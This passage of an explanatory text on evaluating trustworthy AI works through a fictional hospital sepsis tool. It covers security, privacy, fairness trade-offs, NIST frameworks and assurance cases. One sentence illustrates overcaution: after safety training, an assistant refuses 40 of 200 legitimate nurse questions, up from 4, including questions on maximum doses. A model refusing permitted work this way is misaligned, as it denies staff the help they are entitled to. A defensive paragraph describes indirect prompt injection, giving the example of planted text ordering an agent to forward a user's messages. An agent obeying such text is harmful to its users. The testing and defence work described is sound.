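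Suppose the developer closes the hole in the laboratory interface, and a second ten-day exercise finds nothing. The 3/*n* bound doesn't apply, because it holds only when the trials resemble later use, and a real attacker looks for whatever the testers left out. Vassilev and colleagues report that new defences often appear very powerful but soon fail against attacks their designers had not foreseen. They recommend that anyone who proposes a defence also try to break it, but add that researchers often do this badly because it is difficult and slow.

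Mathematical proof would give stronger evidence than a search for flaws. Engineers use formal verification, which proves that a program has a stated property, for some avionics and cryptography, but Vassilev and colleagues say it needs more research before it can handle large models at an acceptable cost. Some proofs instead show limits on assurance. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that detecting adversarial inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly. In June, NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI and, according to the agency, supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating.

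Agents also need tests for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads, such as an order to forward the user's messages. AgentDojo, a test environment, measures how often such text hijacks an agent. Since no known defence stops every such attack, Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to consider building systems on the assumption that injection will sometimes succeed, for example by giving the part that reads web pages fewer permissions. A tester can then check whether a hijacked agent can do any damage, which is often easier than checking whether anyone can hijack it. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the taxonomy, with comments open until December 18. The draft focuses on attacks on agents.

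### Leaks of personal data

The hospital's rule that only treating staff may see a patient's data is the simplest privacy requirement to test. Testers log in with each type of staff account and try to open the records of patients the account holder doesn't treat. A subtler problem is that the model may reveal information about the people whose records it was trained on.

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the model was trained only on patients with a rare disease, finding a person's record in the data reveals that they have the disease. The simplest version exploits the tendency of models to fit their training records better than other records. The attacker measures the model's error on the record and guesses that it was in the training data if the error is below a cut-off, such as the average error on training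 records. In more elaborate versions, the attacker trains substitute models on similar data, learns how their outputs differ between records they were trained on and records they weren't, and applies a statistical test to the real model.

The developer can run these attacks itself because it knows which patients' records were used in training. In the table, an attack that wrongly names 1 per cent of people outside the training data correctly identifies 1.3 per cent of the training patients, which is barely better than guessing. The metric uses a low false-positive rate because an attack that does poorly on average may still identify a handful of patients with near certainty, which an average would hide.

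A simulated attack shows that at least so much information leaks, since a cleverer attacker may extract more. Differential privacy works from the other side and limits how much can leak. It is a property of the training procedure, usually achieved by adding random noise. Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of training data that differ in one person's record, and let *M* be the procedure. For every set *S* of possible results,

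P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

With a small ε, the procedure produces nearly the same results whether or not a given patient took part, so an attacker learns little about that patient's record from the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe δ as the probability that information leaks by accident. Leaving δ aside, one patient's presence can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, but by up to about 22,000 at ε = 10. Readers therefore can't judge the strength of the guarantee from a product sheet that mentions "differential privacy" without giving ε.

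The guarantee covers individual records but not facts about the group, so an attacker might still learn what share of the hospital's patients have HIV. The guarantee also does not resolve questions about consent or about what the tool may infer about people.

Organisations use a privacy assessment to answer questions like these. In December, NIST (2026) released version 1.1 of its voluntary Privacy Framework, designed for use alongside its Cybersecurity Framework. *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a new section covers AI risks such as training without consent and the inference of sensitive details. Organisations using the framework assess how likely a problem is and how much harm it could cause, and they can find problems even when they comply with privacy law. The framework's "Core" lists actions for managing privacy, its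 "Profiles" compare current practice with a target, and its "Tiers" help organisations judge whether their processes and resources are sufficient. The hospital might set a target that the developer receives no names or addresses, find that it currently receives both, and change the data feed before release.

Measurement is less advanced for agents, which pass personal data between many services. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, has drafted a list of 25 privacy risks from agents. *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the consortium aims to have benchmarks based on the list in 2027.

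### Error rates by group

The fairness result in the table is uncertain because it rests on only 220 women and 280 men. The measured gap of 3.2 points is within the limit of five, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 3 points in the women's favour to almost 10 points in the men's. If the measured gap stayed the same, the hospital would need about 6,600 sepsis cases before the whole interval fell within the limit. For smaller groups, such as pregnant women or speakers of a minority language, a single hospital may never have enough cases. It can pool records with other hospitals or report that it doesn't know whether the gap is within the limit.

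More data won't help if the recorded diagnoses are biased. If doctors missed sepsis in poorer patients because they ran too few tests, those cases are absent from the data, and so are the tool's failures to catch them. The tool could then seem to work equally well for rich and poor patients while missing sepsis in many more of the poor. Evaluators have to investigate how the diagnoses were made, for instance by having doctors review a sample of deaths without a recorded cause. The choice of error rate also matters, because several reasonable measures of fairness usually cannot all be satisfied at once.

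### Explanations and documents

An explanation is faithful if it names the inputs that drove the score. Suppose the tool gives a fast pulse as the main reason for a warning. The tester replaces the pulse with a normal value, recalculates the score and compares the drop with the effect of changing an input that the explanation left out. Across 200 warnings, changing the named input should usually affect the score more. The test may mislead because the altered records can describe very unlikely patients, such as someone in severe shock with a normal pulse, and the model may behave differently on real ones.

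A faithful explanation may still be useless to a nurse. To test whether explanations help, the hospital can show nurses a mixture of correct and false warnings, with and without explanations, and count how often they tell correct warnings from false ones. Language models add another difficulty because their written reasons are also output, and may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

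Evidence on accountability and transparency consists largely of documents, such as a description of the training data, a list of known weaknesses and a log of changes. In July 2026, NIST released a draft standard with templates for publicly documenting models and datasets, which list the fields a document should or could contain. An assessor can count the completed fields, but a developer may have filled them with false or empty statements. A better test is to pick 20 old warnings and ask staff to find the model version, the threshold and the person responsible for each. If they can do this for only 12, the log does not work, even if every field in the template is filled in.

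Testers can thus measure reliability and fairness once people have agreed on the metric, the groups and the ground truth. For privacy, they can measure leakage and access, but acceptable use is a matter of judgement. Security tests produce counts that depend on the testers' skill and time. For safety, testers can measure how individual safeguards perform, but listing the hazards takes judgement. For explanations, they can measure faithfulness and nurses' performance. Assessing accountability relies almost entirely on judgement. In its outline, NIST accepts that these methods may never fully apply to some heavily debated questions, including some about ethical behaviour.

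### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is meant to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers had to ask whether intelligence tests measure intelligence or just schooling. The sepsis tool's first test lacked construct validity because its metric for early warning partly measured how late doctors entered their diagnoses.

The problem is widespread in benchmarks for language models, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare their models. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how benchmark designers defined the quality they wanted to measure, chose tasks to represent it and scored the answers. Only about 16 per cent of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.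 The review covers published research benchmarks, so it doesn't show how good companies' private tests are.

A model that scores 95 per cent on a "medical reasoning" test made up of exam questions may have reasoned its way to the answers, or it may have seen the questions in its training data. An evaluator can change a detail that should alter the answer, such as the patient's age or kidney function, and see whether the model's answer changes. The evaluator can also compare the score with another measure of medical reasoning, such as doctors' ratings of the model's advice on new cases, and if the two results conflict, at least one of the measures is not measuring medical reasoning.

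According to NIST, a narrow concept is easier to measure consistently but may leave out much of what the evaluator cares about. To measure user satisfaction, a hospital could count how many nurses switch off the alerts, which a computer can do reliably. It could instead interview the nurses, which is slower and more subjective but may reveal that they leave the alerts on and ignore them.

In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice inviting comments by March 2026 on draft guidance for language models, NIST described consistent practices for valid evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Another NIST publication recommends a more careful statistical treatment of benchmark scores. Executive Gov reports that it highlights generalised linear mixed models, which can estimate the uncertainty of a score more precisely if the evaluator specifies them correctly. More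 precise estimates do not help, however, if the benchmark's questions test the wrong quality.

### NIST's outline and the TEVV-Athlon

NIST has two projects on how to plan an evaluation as a whole. The older one is the outline in its September 2025 consultation on a standard for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). In it, an organisation derives requirements from its objectives and evaluation activities from those requirements, within limits of budget, skill and technique. Under the outline, evaluators should then report what they could and could not measure, how uncertain the results are, and why they preferred one objective to another.

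NIST deliberately did not prescribe particular methods, because AI testing methods change too quickly. TechNet (2025), an association of technology executives, welcomed that choice. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body for the safety of advanced AI, called for separate, detailed guidance on general-purpose systems. That request is reasonable, because a hospital can state the intended use of a sepsis tool in one sentence, while the developer of a general-purpose model can't list all the uses its customers will find. As of July 30, 2026, NIST still had only the outline. It plans to submit a full draft to the American committee that contributes to ISO and IEC, where others will decide the final content.

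The newer project is a method. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced the draft, NIST AI 200-2, on August 7. An evaluator puts together a set of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The name suggests an athletic contest with several disciplines. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages, which might look like this at the hospital:

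1. **Articulate and organize.** The hospital states its objective, which is that patients with sepsis receive treatment sooner without nurses neglecting other patients. It also decides who will use the findings and for which decision.
2. **Define and construct.** It chooses what to measure and how. One Event might be a run on old records, another a simulated night shift with real nurses and recorded patients, and a questionnaire could serve as a Tool. For ideas, staff can consult NIST's Metrology Center, an online collection that links metrics and methods to the characteristics of trustworthy AI, although a listing there implies no endorsement.
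3. **Apply and measure.** Staff carry out the evaluation. On old records the tool warns of 85 per cent of cases in time, but in the simulated shift nurses reach only 60 per cent of those patients within half an hour.
4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** The hospital interprets the results together. Timely warnings followed by a timely visit cover about half of all cases (0.85 × 0.60 = 0.51), so it postpones the purchase and has the developer redesign the alert.

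The draft has received little public commentary. Marks, a consultant on governance and risk, welcomes it because it contains no standard list of tests that every system must pass. He highlights its discussion of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. A developer who tunes a model until it passes a benchmark may have improved little else. According to Marks, NIST therefore recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation, including tests in real conditions. He expects auditors and executives to press for a uniform checklist anyway.

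There is a legitimate reason for that pressure, which Marks acknowledges but treats lightly. If each organisation designs its own evaluation, a hospital can't easily compare two products, and a vendor can choose Events that its product will pass. Marks suggests that anyone who receives an evaluation should find out what it did not test. A vendor's report on the sepsis tool might contain excellent figures from old records but no simulated shift, and the hospital would then have to run one itself.

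## Conflicts between dimensions and the trouble with a single score

Even when a hospital runs every test properly, it can find that improving one result worsens another. If the developer lowers the sepsis tool's threshold to catch more cases, nurses receive more false warnings. If the developer adds noise during training to protect patients' privacy, the model becomes less accurate. Better data and engineering can ease many such conflicts, but a few follow from arithmetic, and no developer can fix those. The hospital should know which kind it faces before it sends a product back.

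### Why error rates differ between groups

Suppose a stricter version of the tool runs in intensive care, where 30 per cent of patients over 65 and 10 per cent of younger patients develop sepsis. The hospital wants the tool to work equally well for both groups and measures three things:

- the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of warnings that are right;
- the false negative rate (FNR), the share of sepsis patients for whom the tool gives no warning;
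- the false positive rate (FPR), the share of patients without sepsis for whom it gives one.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that one equation links all three. Take a group of *N* patients, a proportion *p* of whom have sepsis. The tool gives correct warnings for (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them. For each correct warning there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false warnings by the (1 − *p*)*N* patients without sepsis gives

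FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Now let the PPV be 0.6 and the FNR 0.3 in both groups.

| | Over 65 | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With sepsis | 300 | 100 |
| Correct warnings | 210 | 70 |
| False warnings | 140 | about 47 |
| Without sepsis | 700 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 20% | about 5% |

If sepsis is more common in one group and the tool gives any false warnings, the PPV and the FNR can both be equal across the groups only if the false positive rates differ. If the hospital insisted on a false positive rate of 20 per cent for everyone while keeping the FNRs equal, the tool would send 180 false warnings about younger patients alongside the 70 correct ones. Only 28 per cent of those warnings would be right, and nurses would soon take them less seriously.

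The equation settled a factual dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that high-risk ratings were correct about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County, where 51 per cent of the Black and 39 per cent of the white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, a program that satisfied Northpointe's measure could not also satisfy ProPublica's.

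*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. It considers three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people with the condition, and the same average score in both groups for people without it. Let *y* be the average score of patients with sepsis, *x* the average score of those without, and *p* the group's base rate. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of sepsis cases, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, or *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*). For the older patients this means *x* = 0.43(1 − *y*), and for the younger ones *x* = 0.11(1 − *y*). The same *x* and *y* can satisfy both equations only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which is perfect prediction. Imperfect scores can meet all three conditions only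 if the two groups have equal base rates.

### How much room the theorems leave

Few hospitals need exact equality. If 85 per cent of the intensive-care warnings were right instead of 60 per cent, the false positive rates would be 5.3 and 1.4 per cent. A hospital that tolerates differences of five percentage points could then accept the tool on all three measures, even though the base rates still differ by 20 points.

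In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed a five-point tolerance on each of the three measures and found many workable combinations of error rates as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points. They then searched real data for selections of people that met all three limits. For predicting employment among women and men, with base rates of 44 and 49 per cent, they found such selections at every list size. For a German exam in Ukraine, with base rates of 27 per cent in rural areas and 9 per cent in urban areas, they found none. Because the search used the true outcomes to choose people, a model that has to predict those outcomes may be unable to find a fair selection even where one exists.

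More recent work puts a size on the conflict. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. They add up the miscalibration within groups and the differences in average score between groups, with suitable weights, and prove that the total equals

mean squared error × [P(group | condition) − P(group | no condition)].

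If half of the intensive-care patients are over 65, older patients make up 75 per cent of those with sepsis and about 44 per cent of those without. The second factor is therefore about 0.31, and the developer cannot change it. The developer can, however, reduce the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between score and outcome. Halving it halves the total unfairness the hospital must distribute among the measures. In experiments on COMPAS data, standard methods for correcting unfairness tended to reduce one violation while increasing another, and they increased the total because they also made the predictions less accurate.

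This is a good reason for a hospital to ask for better data on the patients whom the tool predicts badly before asking for a fairness correction. But gaps in opposite directions cancel in the total, so two large violations can add up to a small number. The proof also depends on the recorded diagnoses being correct.

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) offers a different way around this conflict. It proves that equal error rates and equal predictive values are compatible if people change their behaviour in response to the classifier. That could matter for tax audits, where people decide whether to comply, but not for sepsis prediction, because patients do not decide whether to develop sepsis.

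### Which measure to keep

Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation, but *Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2025) surveys philosophers who do. Brian Hedden holds that calibration within groups is the only statistical measure that fairness requires, because a score should provide the same evidence about anyone who receives it. If a score of 0.7 meant a one-in-five risk for women and a one-in-three risk for men, a nurse who treated equal scores equally would neglect men. Hu objects that people belong to countless groups at once. A score calibrated for women and for men may still be miscalibrated for women over 80 on dialysis, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group.

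Babic and Johnson King start from the idea that a decision-maker should care equally about each group, and compare the groups' ratios of false positives to false negatives. In the intensive-care example, the tool gives 140 false warnings and misses 90 cases among older patients, compared with about 47 and 30 among younger ones. The ratio is about 1.6 in both groups, so the tool passes this test even though its false positive rates differ by a factor of four. Lazar and Stone ask whether a model is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and whether the developer could improve it without an unreasonable loss for others. Their criterion is harder to compute, but it focuses on something a developer can act on.

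The false positive rate is a flawed target because it can fall without anyone being better off. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes this problem in the courts. Suppose the hospital also connects the tool to 2,100 older outpatients who come for eye checks, and none of them triggers a warning. The 140 false warnings are now divided by 2,800 healthy older people instead of 700. The rate drops from 20 to 5 per cent, level with the younger group, even though older patients in intensive care receive the same warnings as before.

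Research on health data also supports checking calibration first. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) analysed how the best possible predictor would behave when groups differ in various ways. In all the cases they studied without selection bias, the best predictor that could use group membership was calibrated in each group, but its error rates generally differed between groups. Unequal error rates are therefore weak evidence of a bad model, and equal ones can be a sign that the developer made predictions worse for some people. If the data systematically under-represent some patients, neither calibration nor error rates can be compared reliably across groups without assumptions about how that happened.

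The remaining choice should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. Because a missed case of sepsis does far more harm than a false warning, the hospital has good reason to require equal miss rates across groups and accept the gap in false positives. The same gap matters much more with COMPAS, where a false positive could keep someone in jail. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) goes further and argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have only a vague connection to what happens to people. The hospital can at least partly address this by comparing how soon patients in each group receive treatment.

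### Conflicts that better engineering can ease

Privacy protection can conflict with other dimensions of trustworthiness, but better methods can ease the conflict. The noise added for differential privacy does the most damage where data are scarce. If the hospital publishes the number of sepsis cases in a group with noise that typically shifts the count by 10, a count of 400 among 5,000 patients remains useful, but a count of 4 among 50 becomes worthless. During private training, the developer limits each record's influence on the model and adds noise at every step, so patterns that occur in only a few records tend to disappear.

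Small groups also face the greatest privacy risk without the noise. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), researchers planted a test record in a set of coloured handwritten digits and measured how strongly the trained model revealed its presence. The measured lower bound on ε, the leakage parameter, was 1.145 when the record belonged to a minority subgroup and 0.043 when it belonged to the majority. This means the record could change the probability of some result by a factor of at least 3.1 for the minority and 1.04 for the majority. A defence that removed easily memorised records from the training data removed more minority records and reduced accuracy for those groups. Digits are a toy problem, but the mechanism is general, because a model can learn a rare pattern only from the few people who show it.

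The size of the effect varies greatly with the method. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) cites several studies in which private training widened accuracy gaps for under-represented groups, but notes that many evaluations covered only one family of models. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) tested programs that produce artificial records resembling real ones. When the researchers fitted a separate model to each group, strong privacy put the minority at a disadvantage. With a simpler method, privacy had no visible effect, apparently because the method's own approximations outweighed the noise. A review of medical applications, *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), also concludes that the effect depends heavily on context.

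The largest recent experiment shows how much a developer can recover. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise five findings on chest X-rays, using 591,884 images from five datasets. They compared models trained without privacy protection with models trained under a strict privacy limit of ε ≤ 1. They measured the chance, in per cent, that a model scores a random patient with a finding higher than a random patient without it. Guessing would give 50.

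A model first trained on labelled everyday photographs lost 17.8 points on average, compared with 5.1 for one first trained on other chest X-rays. On the smallest dataset, with 12,000 training images, the first model's score fell from 88.5 to 59.4 and the second's from 94.3 to 90.5. Starting from X-rays also gave the best results under privacy protection for the demographic subgroup that the models served worst.

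However, the X-rays used for the first round of learning also came from patients, and the privacy protection in the second round does not cover those patients. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues made the first round private as well, the average under the strict limit fell from 82.1 to 77.2, still well above the 66.8 of the model that started from photographs.

NIST notes that accuracy can also conflict with robustness. To protect the sepsis model against tampered readings or faulty thermometers, a developer can train it to give the same result when the temperature changes by up to one degree. But the model then has to ignore mild fevers, which may be an early sign of sepsis in frail patients. In an invented test on 500 cases, the ordinary model catches 425 with correct readings and 310 with altered ones, while the hardened model catches 410 and 395. The ordinary model catches more cases overall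 unless more than 15 per cent of readings are wrong. This threshold assumes accidental faults, because an attacker would choose which patients' readings to alter. A second thermometer might remove most of the conflict and cost less than either model.

Training a language model for one purpose can also change its other behaviour, because the same parameters produce all of it. For example, a hospital assistant might refuse 150 of 200 dangerous requests about drugs and 4 of 200 legitimate questions from nurses. After safety training, it might refuse 196 of the dangerous requests but also 40 of the legitimate questions, including questions about maximum doses. A safety report that gave only the first figure would show the improvement and omit the increase in wrongful refusals. The developer can add legitimate questions to the training examples and try again, but will discover the problem only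 by rerunning the tests for every dimension after training for one.

NIST also mentions a conflict between interpretability and privacy. If the tool explains a warning by showing the nurse three similar past patients, she may recognise one of them. An explanation based on pulse and blood pressure avoids this risk but gives her a less vivid comparison.

### Four ways to combine the results

A hospital that compares several products may want one number for each. If a tool scores 0.95 on six dimensions and 0.30 on the seventh, its average is 0.86, which suggests a good product, but its minimum is 0.30. The rule for combining scores can determine which product ranks first, as four fictitious tools show. For these tools, the reliability score is the share of cases caught, and the fairness score falls from 1 to 0 as the gap between women and men grows from 0 to 20 percentage points.

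| Tool | Reliability | Privacy | Fairness | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.40 | **0.78** | 0.40 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | **0.70** |
| C | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

A has the highest average. Averaging lets a gain on one dimension make up for an equal loss on another. Here all patients get better privacy, but the tool serves one sex worse, with a 12-point gap. Weights change how large a gain is needed to offset a given loss, but they still allow the offset. The result also depends on the scale. If the fairness score reached 0 at a gap of 15 points instead of 20, A would average 0.71 and C 0.73, although neither product had changed.

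Money is one possible common scale. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced a draft guide for expressing technology risks, including those from AI, in financial, mission and reputational terms that executives can compare with other risks. Such comparisons help a board divide a limited budget between cybersecurity and privacy, but they do not show that a hospital may expose patients' records because it saved money elsewhere.

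The minimum, which follows NIST's remark about the weakest characteristics most literally, selects B. Only the worst score counts, so high scores on other dimensions can't compensate for it. A tool with 0.30 on all seven dimensions would tie with the one that had 0.95 on six and 0.30 on the seventh. Like the average, the minimum needs a common scale. Measurement error biases it downward, because one unlucky result is enough to lower it.

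The hospital can also require a product to meet a threshold on each dimension. If the thresholds are a reliability of 0.80, a privacy score of 0.55 and a gap of at most five points, only C passes. The hospital's original requirements followed this rule. Each threshold can keep its own unit. Exceeding one threshold earns no credit and doesn't make up for missing another. A tiny difference can decide whether a product passes, since 79.9 per cent fails and 80.1 per cent passes. The hospital may also find that no products pass, or that six do.

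The last method produces a list of options instead of a single winner. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. B dominates D, so the hospital can drop D without deciding which dimensions matter most. A, B and C remain, and they form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The method often eliminates few options because it makes no assumption about whether strength on one dimension can make up for weakness on another. If rankings on seven dimensions were unrelated, one of two products would beat the other on all seven in only one of 64 comparisons on average.

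A frontier is more useful when it shows how much of one dimension is lost for each gain in another. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) calculates a frontier between fairness and the predictive information in a model's inputs, and finds that the difference in base rates determines its slope. The sepsis tool's developer could use tests to produce a similar curve, showing how many more cases the tool misses for each point by which the gap between groups shrinks.

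A sensible way for a hospital to choose a product is to first apply thresholds to the dimensions it will not trade off, then discard the dominated products and openly debate those that remain. A single score can still help track one product over time if the scores it combines are shown alongside it.

### Who may settle a trade-off

Measurements can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is but, according to NIST, not how to resolve it, because that depends on the values at stake in the context. NIST asks organisations to resolve trade-offs "in a manner that is both transparent and appropriately justifiable". It also makes everyone involved in developing and using AI jointly responsible for determining whether the technology suits a purpose, and wants a broad set of interested parties to inform the decision to deploy.

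NIST does not say who decides when those parties disagree. In practice the developer often decides by default, because it chooses the amount of privacy noise and the training objective before a hospital sees the product. The hospital can regain some control by asking for two or three versions with test results for each. Its board can then choose among them, within the limits of the law, after hearing from nurses and patients' representatives. In the intensive-care example, patients over 65 have a particular claim to be heard because they receive most of the false warnings.

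An outsider could challenge the justification only if it were specific. The hospital might record that it kept the miss rate at 30 per cent and the share of correct warnings at 60 per cent in both age groups, and that it accepted false positive rates of 20 and 5 per cent as the arithmetical consequence. It would also give its reason, name the people who decided and those who objected, and state what would make it reconsider, such as a new model accurate enough to bring the gap between the false positive rates below five points.

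## Assurance cases: arguing from evidence to a claim

The hospital now has a table of test results and a written reason for each trade-off. Someone still has to argue that these justify using the tool on the wards. That argument is the assurance case, which engineers call a safety case when the claim is only about safety.

### Origins in philosophy and in accidents

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin analysed such arguments in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). He thought that formal logic fitted few of the arguments people make in courts or in science, and he divided those arguments into six parts. For the hospital, the *claim* might be that the tool will warn of sepsis in time on its wards. The *data* are the 425 timely warnings in 500 past cases. A *warrant* justifies the step from data to claim. Here it is the principle that a tool that worked for last year's patients will work for this year's.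 *Backing* supports the warrant, for instance with figures showing that the mix of patients has hardly changed. A *qualifier* such as "probably" gives the strength of the claim, and a *rebuttal* names circumstances in which the claim would fail, such as the opening of a cancer ward.

In these terms, the developer's first test had data and a claim but no stated warrant. Toulmin's rebuttals appear in modern assurance cases as defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) lists his notation among several that let authors record such doubts.

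Industries adopted safety cases in response to accidents. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham crash of 1988. The construction industry is the latest to adopt them, for high-rise housing, after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017 killed 72 people.

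Under the older approach, regulators prescribed equipment and procedures, and companies had to comply. With safety cases, the regulator sets goals, and the company chooses how to meet them and must show that it has. Habli and colleagues explain that prescriptive rules risk falling behind in fast-changing industries, which is also NIST's reason for not prescribing methods of testing AI. The drawback is that regulators who used to check compliance with a list now have to judge an argument written by an applicant who wants approval.

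### Two notations

Long arguments in prose are hard to check, so engineers draw them as diagrams. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s, and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) comes from the London safety firm Adelard. The two notations have much the same parts under different names.

| Part of an argument about the sepsis tool | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
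| The tool warns of at least 80% of sepsis cases before staff begin treatment | Goal | Claim |
| Argue from the tool's performance on past records | Strategy | Argument |
| 425 timely warnings in 500 cases | Solution | Evidence |
| Adult patients, general wards | Context | Part of the claim's wording |
| This year's patients resemble last year's | Assumption | Side claim |

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, sets out a stricter form of CAE that includes side claims. GSN has an extra symbol, a small black square, that links a step to a separate argument about how far to trust that step. Habli and colleagues attach this symbol to the list of hazards, where whoever writes the case has to explain why the team believes the list is complete.

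Authors often leave out the argument in the second row. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) identifies this gap in a published template for cases about language models. In the template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, so readers have to guess why the evidence bears on the claim.

### A case for the sepsis tool

Suppose that the developer has closed the hole in the laboratory interface and redesigned the alert, leaving the model unchanged. The hospital writes this top claim:

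> Version 2.1 of the tool, with the threshold at 0.6, meets the hospital's requirements when trained nurses use it to monitor adults on the general wards.

Each phrase limits what the hospital has to prove. The claim does not cover version 2.2, a lower threshold, agency nurses without training, newborns or intensive care. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists scope as one of four components of a case for an advanced language model, along with objectives, arguments and evidence. Scope is harder to define for such general-purpose models.

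Under the top claim, the hospital places seven subclaims, one for each of NIST's characteristics. All the figures are fictitious.

| Dimension | Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity and reliability | The tool warns of at least 80% of cases before treatment, with at most 4 false warnings per correct one | 425 of 500 past cases; 3.5 false warnings | The records show when treatment began |
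| Safety | Staff learn within ten minutes if data stop arriving | Slowest alert in 60 deliberate cuts: 7 minutes | Real faults resemble the deliberate cuts |
| Security and resilience | Nobody with an ordinary login can change a score | No successful attack in a second ten-day exercise | Attackers have no better methods than the testers |
| Accountability and transparency | Staff can trace each warning to a model version, a threshold and a responsible person | 20 of 20 old warnings traced | Nobody can alter the log |
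| Explainability and interpretability | Explanations help nurses to tell correct warnings from false ones | 78% right with explanations, 66% without | Nurses read the explanations on a busy shift |
| Privacy | Outsiders cannot tell whose records trained the model | A simulated attack identified 1.3% of training patients while wrongly naming 1% of others | No much stronger attack exists |
| Fairness | The share of timely warnings differs by at most 5 points between women and men | 3.2 points in 500 cases | Doctors diagnose sepsis equally well in both |

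The step from the seven subclaims to the top claim needs its own side claim, that the requirements cover everything that matters on these wards. The hospital can defend this claim with its hazard analysis and interviews with nurses, but cannot prove it.

Reviewers then look for defeaters. One nurse objects that the treatment times may be wrong. In an emergency, a doctor may tell her to give antibiotics at once and enter the order an hour later, so a warning that looks early may have come after the first dose. The objection is credible because Habli and colleagues describe the same practice in a study of drug infusions in intensive care. The hospital compares the 425 timely warnings with the log of its electronic drug cabinets, which shows when staff take out each dose. For seven patients, the antibiotic left the cabinet before the warning. Correcting for these lowers the share of timely warnings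 from 85 to 83.6 per cent, and the lower end of its 95 per cent interval from about 82 to just over 80. The subclaim still holds, and the hospital adds the objection, the check and the corrected figure to the case.

A statistician raises a defeater that the hospital cannot answer. With only 500 cases, the true gap between women and men could be almost ten points. Settling the question would take 6,600 cases, which the hospital would need more than four years to collect at 400 a quarter. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), an unresolved defeater in Assurance 2.0 leaves its claim and every claim above it unsupported. The top claim therefore fails for now, even if nobody doubts the other six subclaims.

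The hospital could weaken the subclaim to a gap of at most ten points, which the data support, or keep the limit of five and accept the doubt as a residual risk. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, recommend weighing the likelihood and consequences of such a risk, making the decision consciously and recording it in the case. About 176 of the 400 cases each quarter are women. If the men's rate stayed the same and the gap were ten points instead of five, about nine more women a quarter would go without a timely warning, although staff would still look for sepsis as they do today. The board accepts this risk for one year while the hospital pools its records with four others. The board also gives a named doctor the authority to withdraw the tool and has the case revised whenever the tool or the wards change.

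### Methods made for AI

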